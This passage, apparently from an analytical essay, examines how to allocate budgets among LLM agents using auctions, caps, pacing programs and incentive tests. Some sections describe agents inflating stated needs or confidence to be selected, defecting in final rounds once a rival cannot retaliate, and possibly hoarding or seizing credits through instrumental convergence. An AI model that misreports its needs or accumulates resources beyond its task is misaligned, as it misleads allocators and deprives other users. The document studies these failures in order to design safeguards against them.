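A balance can also grow or shrink without any decision to save. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had three agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another for 40 rounds. Each saw its current wealth and a clue about the outcome, then divided its wealth among the possible outcomes. In one market the clues differed in reliability, and the agent with the most reliable clue ended up with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs.

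The agents had to bet everything in each round, so they could not hold money back. The best way to divide a bet in such a market depends on what the agent knows, not on its wealth. The result shows that a recent model can turn good information into money over many rounds, but it gives little evidence about restraint. An allocator might also mistake a large balance for a sign of past patience when its owner was only better informed.

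### Restraint towards a rival

Agents can also hold back because a rival may respond in the next round. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this with the Kelly mechanism, which divides a resource in proportion to bids. If an agent bids x, its rivals bid X in total and the whole resource is worth V to it, its payoff in that round is

V · x / (x + X) − x.

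With two agents and V = 2, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium. Each gets half the resource, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and keep 0.9. An agent that expects its rival to bid 0.1 can do better for one round by bidding about 0.35, which earns it 1.21. Low bids therefore last only if the agents give weight to payoffs in later rounds.

The prompt largely determined whether agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro bid selfishly. Agents told to maximise their payoff for the current round and ignore later ones settled at the selfish equilibrium. Agents given a goal covering several rounds changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. The agents reached the low-bid outcome when the prompt included an explanation of why lower bids would benefit everyone, a suggestion to bid low as a signal, and instructions to match a cooperative rival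 and punish an exploitative one.

Yao and colleagues describe this as a tendency to cooperate. The clearest bidding result could equally reflect obedience, because the prompt supplied the strategy. Still, the agents took the number of remaining rounds into account. In a related ten-round game, two agents each chose a quantity, and a larger total reduced the profit per unit for both. After settling on the cooperative quantity of 3.75, one agent chose 4.5 in the ninth round and 5.25 in the last, when its rival could no longer retaliate. When the prompt didn't say whether to plan for one round or several, the agents' behaviour became unstable and varied between models.

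This is a promising sign for allowances, which also depend on the agent knowing how many rounds are left. But the agents had no budget to spend across rounds. A bid reduced the payoff immediately and affected later rounds only through the rival's reaction. A fixed total for all ten rounds would make the game a test of allowances, especially if the rival were a program that bid the same amount whatever the agent did. Any saving would then have to come from the agent's concern for its own later rounds.

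## Designing allocation rules for agents that may not respond to budgets

An operator who must allocate a resource now can choose rules that do little damage if agents ignore their budgets. Which rule to choose depends on whether agents respond to the benefit of getting the resource and whether they treat a falling balance as a loss.

### Four kinds of agent

In the example of one token and two rounds, let B be the weight an agent gives to meeting its current need, and D the weight it gives to having no token left. A saved token is worth 2.8 on average, so the agent makes a request in the first round if

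B × need > D × 2.8.

The table sets each weight to 1 or 0. When both are 0, the formula gives no prediction, so the last row assumes an agent that habitually asks only when its need is 10.

| What the agent responds to | First round, need of 10 | First round, need of 1 | Average need met over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and depletion | Requests | Saves | 4.24 |
| Benefit only | Requests | Requests | 2.8 |
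| Depletion only | Saves | Saves | 0 |
| Neither, but honest by habit | Requests | Does not request | 3.6 |

The agent in the first row fits the theory. It doesn't have to weigh the two things exactly, because it makes the right first-round choice whenever D is between about 0.36 and 3.6 times B. But a user who tells the agent that tonight's job matters above all else raises B and may push D/B below 0.36.

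An agent that responds only to the benefit inflates every request. If agents must submit a number instead of a yes or no, it reports 10 regardless of its need. In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agents that raised their stated confidence to get selected behaved much like this, although they had no balance to protect.

An agent that responds only to depletion requests too little, so its user gets nothing. An operator who looks at total use could easily mistake it for a success, because it stays within its allowance and never sends a misleading request.

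The habitually honest agent is useful to the allocator, but it would send the same requests with unlimited tokens, so the allowance isn't what makes it honest. The honest lists that Hoshino and colleagues obtained from language models may have come from a habit of this kind. An allowance can hurt such an agent. If it has 20 tokens for 100 rounds and a one-in-five chance of a high need (10) in each round, it will sometimes have more than 20 high needs, and the cap will block about 1.6 high-need requests per period on average. The habit may also disappear when a user tells the agent to take as much as it can.

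### Hard caps

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe two research agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. They propose a software-enforced contract that limits time and each resource, such as tokens, searches or money, and ends the run when the agent reaches any limit. An agent that delegates work can pass on only part of its own budget, so it can't get around the limit by creating helpers. In tests on tasks with repeated revisions, the contracts cut token use by 90%.

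Ye and Tan give two reasons for enforcing limits from outside. Language models often exceed a tight limit that appears only in the prompt. And most agents exist for a single task, so penalising one afterwards is pointless.

A cap works for all four kinds of agent and preserves one part of the scheme, the division of the total. If five laboratories have 20 tokens each, none can take more than 20 slots. But a laboratory whose agent responds only to the benefit would still use up its tokens in the first 20 rounds and meet needs worth about 56, as in the earlier example.

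The operator could instead issue one token every five rounds. That agent would still spend each token at the first opportunity and meet needs worth 56, but its user would no longer go 80 rounds without service. Agents that plan would do worse, because they couldn't carry tokens from a quiet stretch to a busy one. Even a perfect planner would meet needs worth only about 141, whereas simply waiting for a need of 10 yields about 184 with a single allowance of 20 tokens. Short periods therefore make sense if the operator expects few agents to plan.

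### Programs that manage the balance

Another option is to take the balance out of the language model's hands. Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions*, analyse a very simple pacing program. After each round it sets

new bid = old bid + η × (ρ − payment),

where ρ is the average amount it can afford per round and η controls how quickly the bid moves. A laboratory with 20 credits for 100 rounds has ρ = 0.2, and the recommended η is 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds, or 0.1. Each loss then raises its bid by 0.02. If it wins at a price of 1, its bid falls by 0.08, which takes four losses to recover, so it wins every fifth round.

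If the program's first bid is ρ, it never runs out of credits. It also wins at least its budget share of the T rounds minus 3√T, even if all its rivals collude, as long as the rivals' budgets are enforced. A laboratory with a fifth of all credits would therefore win at least 1,700 of 10,000 rounds. For 225 rounds or fewer, the formula gives that laboratory zero or less, so it guarantees no wins.

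The program treats all wins as equally valuable. Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if everyone uses it in a first-price auction with equal budgets, the participants win in a fixed rotation after an initial period. The five laboratories would therefore return to the rota that the auction was meant to improve on.

Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, study a program that does take need into account. It bids a multiple of the agent's value, so a need of 10 produces a bid ten times as high as a need of 1. It lowers the multiple after overspending and raises it after underspending. They ask whether a strategic rival could exploit this predictable program in a second-price auction. They compare the rival's result with the most it could get by committing to a plan of up to two phases, with the program responding as well as possible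 to each. Under a mild condition on the values, a rival can beat this benchmark by at most order T^(2/3) over T rounds, which becomes negligible per round as T grows.

That protects the program from rivals, but not from the agent it serves. The proof assumes the agent's value is known, but here a language model would have to report it. If the agent doubled every report, the program would halve its multiple and the bids would stay the same. But if the agent reports 10 in every round, the program can't tell high needs from low ones. It will still spread the credits over the whole period, so the user has some left in the last week, but wins will no longer depend on need.

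A program therefore restores pacing but doesn't make the agent's reports honest. An operator could give the program evidence of need that the agent doesn't control, such as a deadline the user entered. That evidence has to be informative, since Ramp's separate controller mostly did no better than chance at judging a task's prospects from the work so far.

### Guarantees that hold whatever rivals do

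The bidding strategy of Lin and colleagues guarantees an agent 2 − √2 (about 59%) of its ideal utility, minus an error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. This holds even if all the other agents waste their credits or collude.

The randomness is necessary because no fixed bid can secure more than half of ideal utility. Suppose credits are scaled so that a laboratory with a small share has one for each round of its fair share, and it always bids the same amount b when its need is high. If b is 2 or more, its credits cover at most half of its fair share of rounds. If b is below 2, rivals can outbid it for more than half of the period by bidding slightly more than b in every round until their credits run out.

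Lin and colleagues instead draw each bid evenly from the range between 0 and 1 + √2, or about 2.41. If the rivals bid x in every round, with x between 1 and 2.41, their credits last for a fraction 1/x of the period. During that time the laboratory outbids them with probability 1 − x/2.41, and afterwards it always wins. The fraction of its high-need rounds that it wins is

(1/x) · (1 − x/2.41) + (1 − 1/x) = 1 − 1/2.41 ≈ 0.59.

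The rivals' bid x cancels out, so they gain nothing by choosing it cleverly. The full proof also covers rivals whose bids change over time.

There isn't much room for improvement. Lin and colleagues show that no strategy that always draws from the same distribution can guarantee an agent more than 60% of its ideal utility in this auction, and they cite a proof that no mechanism can guarantee every agent more than about 63%. Csóka reports that later work passed 60% with simple strategies by adding subsidies. When five equal agents all followed the random strategy in Lin and colleagues' simulations, each got about 67%, the most any allocation could provide with the needs they assumed.

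This property is valuable when some agents don't plan. The earlier mixed-population calculation showed how often careless requests can displace urgent ones, and the guarantee limits that harm over a long period. At 100 rounds, however, the error term is roughly 0.2 times an unspecified constant, so the guarantee is weak for short budget periods.

It also covers only an agent that follows the strategy. Suppose a laboratory with 20 credits draws its bids from the right range but bids in every round, regardless of its need, while its rivals stay out of the early rounds. The laboratory pays 1.21 credits per win on average and can afford about 15 wins before its balance falls below the highest bid in that range. Those wins meet needs worth about 43 in total. If the laboratory had bid only when its need was 10, the same number of wins would have been worth about 150.

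A program could draw the bids and track the balance, but it would still need the agent to report whether the current need was in the top fifth.

The same limit applies to results about equilibria. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* explains that if every agent has a strategy with such a guarantee, every agent gets at least the guaranteed amount in any equilibrium, because an agent getting less would switch to that strategy. An agent that ignores later rounds may do badly for the whole period and never switch.

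### Simpler interfaces

Some agents may care about the result but work out the wrong bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether an easier interface helps. It compared a sealed-bid second-price auction with an ascending clock, in which the price rises in steps and each bidder only has to say whether it will stay in. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which its final rival dropped out, so the two formats lead to the same result if everyone bids honestly.

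The clock auction is obviously strategy-proof, meaning that at any point where a bidder might depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing. A bidder who values the item at 10 can see that staying in at a price of 6 is safe without imagining what its rivals might do.

The table shows the average bid minus the bidder's value. Values ranged from 0 to 49 dollars.

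| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The clock brought all four averages closer to zero, and the very large errors mostly disappeared. The evidence for step-by-step questions was less clear in matching. Claude got about 8% of the questions wrong, and the researchers had no common scale to compare those mistakes with errors in complete rankings.

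Better explanations also reduced errors in sealed bids. Zhu and colleagues found that the average error, counting overbids and underbids alike, fell from $3.20 to $1.95 when they explained in the prompt that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays. The average error fell to $1.29 when they described what happens after a win and after a loss. Neither improvement was significant in a stricter test that treated the four models as the units of comparison.

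Prompting models to reason more was less reliable. Prompts to consider what opponents would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, with no detectable improvement in the bids.

Zhu and colleagues chose these older models because they still made enough mistakes to study. They found that a clock helps little when a model already bids close to honestly, so it may not help a current reasoning model.

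With an allowance, the clock would show prices in credits, so the honest choice would no longer be obvious within the round. A program could use an estimate of the shadow price to convert a slot's price from credits into units of need, then ask the agent whether its current need is higher. This would help an agent that cares about later rounds but can't estimate the shadow price. An agent that responds only to the benefit would say yes even with a need of 1.

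### Training on whole budget periods

An agent has a reason to save its budget only if it is trained on whole budget periods or given a goal that includes later rounds. Teaching it to obey a limit is different, because an agent can learn to stop at 1,000 tokens without learning that a request saved today may be worth more tomorrow. Ye and Tan mention BudgetThinker, for example, which inserts control markers while a model writes and uses reinforcement learning to make it keep to a token budget.

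An agent trained to value credits may come to value resources in general. More money, computing time or access makes almost any long task easier, so many AI safety researchers expect agents with very different goals to seek them, an idea called instrumental convergence. During training, the size of an agent's balance may predict reward just as well as whether its credits will meet a greater need later. An agent that learned to value a larger balance for itself might ask for credits it had no use for, refuse to return spare ones or try to take another agent's. Farquhar and colleagues' short-sighted training is meant to avoid long-range incentives of this kind.

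A developer can respond by limiting what an agent gains from accumulating credits. Credits that buy a single resource and expire at the end of the period are not worth saving beyond it, and if the return counts only rewards up to that point, training does not reward the attempt. Training can also include periods in which credits expire early or the agent has more than it can use, so that holding on to them lowers its reward. Besides, an agent trained on any long job with limited resources already has some reason to avoid running out.

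Training need not reward acquisitiveness, but that doesn't guarantee what the agent will generalise. The nearest evidence is Wang and Xu's experiment, in which patience learned in a ball game carried over to similar games but not to maths problems. If that is typical, an agent is less likely to develop a general tendency to acquire resources, but also less likely to show useful restraint on new kinds of work. Rewarding the agent for needs met over the whole period seems safer than rewarding it for unspent tokens, which makes the balance itself a goal.

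### Whether a changing prompt breaks a truthful mechanism

Guo (2026) goes further in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, and claims that some truthful mechanisms cannot work for language models. Guo argues that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG) fails because a model's preferences depend on its prompt.

VCG extends the second-price auction to choices among any set of outcomes. It selects the outcome with the highest total reported value. As *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) explains, it then charges each agent for the total value that the others lose because that agent takes part. In symbols, the charge is

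(others' value without the agent) − (others' value with the agent).

Guo considers a model that prefers outcome a under its actual prompt but would prefer outcome b under another. By the theorem, for some assignment of prompts, the model can gain by reporting the values it would have had under the other prompt.

In the proof, however, the charge has the opposite sign, so the agent receives money for harming others. Suppose, for example, that the agent values schedule a at 10 and schedule b at 6, while the others value them at 5 and 0. Schedule a has the higher total, 15 against 6. Under the other prompt, the agent would have valued a at 0 and b at 8. If it reports those numbers, b wins by 8 to 5.

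| Agent's report | Schedule chosen | Its actual value | Standard charge | Net gain | Charge in Guo's proof | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| As under the other prompt | b | 6 | 5 | 1 | −5 | 11 |

With the standard charge, the false report leaves the agent 9 worse off, which is the difference between the two schedules' total values. The agent's loss always equals this difference. An honest report leads VCG to choose the outcome with the highest total, given the others' reports, so the difference is never negative and the deviation in the proof never benefits the agent. The proof therefore does not support the theorem.

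Prompt dependence doesn't by itself cause a problem for VCG. VCG makes honesty optimal whatever values an agent has, and the allocator doesn't need to know those values or where they came from. Guo writes in the discussion of limitations that the argument assumes agents know their values under the actual prompt, which is the situation in which the classical guarantee applies.

A user can still lose if an agent's instructions change after it wins a slot. If the agent paid 8 for a slot worth 10 under its original prompt, and new instructions reduce that value to 1, the user has lost 7. If the prompt misstates what the user wants, VCG will elicit the wrong values. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs* notes that VCG may no longer be strategy-proof when the best outcome is too hard to find and the mechanism selects a worse one. Even when a mechanism is strategy-proof, a model may not bid truthfully.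 Albayaydh and Zhao found that a small model rarely bid its exact value.

Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead of VCG. Zhu and colleagues' results give some support to that advice because such mechanisms are easier to follow, but they don't show that VCG is impossible. VCG also relies on money that has value outside the mechanism. If an allowance replaces that money, it is again unclear whether the agent cares about having less later.

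### A test for an incentive effect

An operator can test whether an agent responds to its budget before relying on an allowance. The operator keeps the task and the current need the same, changes only the balance and the number of rounds left, and compares the agent's requests with those a planner would make.

The calculation is simple if later needs are 10 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, and a token always secures the resource. Suppose the agent has k tokens and m rounds remain after the current one. If k is larger than m, at least one token is spare, and the agent should request the resource for any need above zero. Otherwise it should make a request only if its current need exceeds

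1 + 9 × (chance of at least k needs of 10 in the next m rounds).

If the agent saves its last token, the token will later meet a need worth 1, or worth 10 if enough high needs arrive to use every token. With one token and one later round, the saved token's expected value is 2.8, as before.

| Tokens left | 1 later round | 5 later rounds | 10 later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
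| 2 | 0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

If the current job is worth 5, a planner should save its token in three of the nine cells (one token with five or ten later rounds, and two tokens with ten later rounds) and make a request in the other six. An agent that counts all later rounds at half weight has thresholds half as high, at most 4.5, so it would make a request in all nine cells. With a job worth 2, it would save in the same three cells as the planner does with a job worth 5. Repeating the test with jobs worth 2 and 8 would therefore narrow down where the agent switches, and so how much weight it gives to later rounds.

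The test could run as follows:

1. Tell the agent its balance, the number of later rounds, how often high needs occur and that a spent token will not return. Don't advise it to save.
2. Use the tools and the kind of work that the allowance will cover, and start a new run for every choice.
3. Record the request before a cap or pacing program can change it. Every cell has at least one token, so the cap never explains a refusal to ask.
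4. Repeat each cell about 40 times. A difference between requesting 50% and 80% of the time is then about three standard errors.
5. Add runs in which the tokens expire after the current round. All the thresholds then fall to zero, and an agent that still saves is reacting to the sight of a budget, not to what the tokens will buy.
6. In separate runs with unlimited tokens, change whether getting the resource improves the agent's result. This shows whether it responds to the benefit.

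The operator should judge the agent by its requests rather than its explanations. When Zhu and colleagues told the agents why honest bidding was safe, bids improved, but none of the 600 plans the agents wrote under that prompt repeated the reason.

An agent's pattern of requests indicates what it responds to. An agent that makes a request whenever the job has value, even a value of only 2, regardless of its token balance, probably responds only to the benefit. One that never makes a request, even when the job is worth 10 or it has tokens to spare, may respond only to depletion. If an agent's requests change with its balance but not with the number of rounds left, it is probably following a rule of thumb, such as making fewer requests when the balance looks low. That rule could work well enough in the middle of a period but waste tokens near the end.

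A follow-up test can help show whether the agent reasoned poorly or lacked a motive to save tokens. The operator tells the agent the threshold for its situation and explains that a saved token is worth that much on average. If the agent now chooses correctly, it probably needed help with the calculation, and a program that supplies the shadow price may be enough. If it still requests the resource for a need of 1, a clearer display is unlikely to help.

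The operator should also repeat the test with real users' instructions. An agent may save under a neutral prompt but spend its whole budget when told to finish tonight's job no matter what. If users can write such instructions, the cap will still limit how much each of them takes, but the operator shouldn't treat a request as evidence of need.
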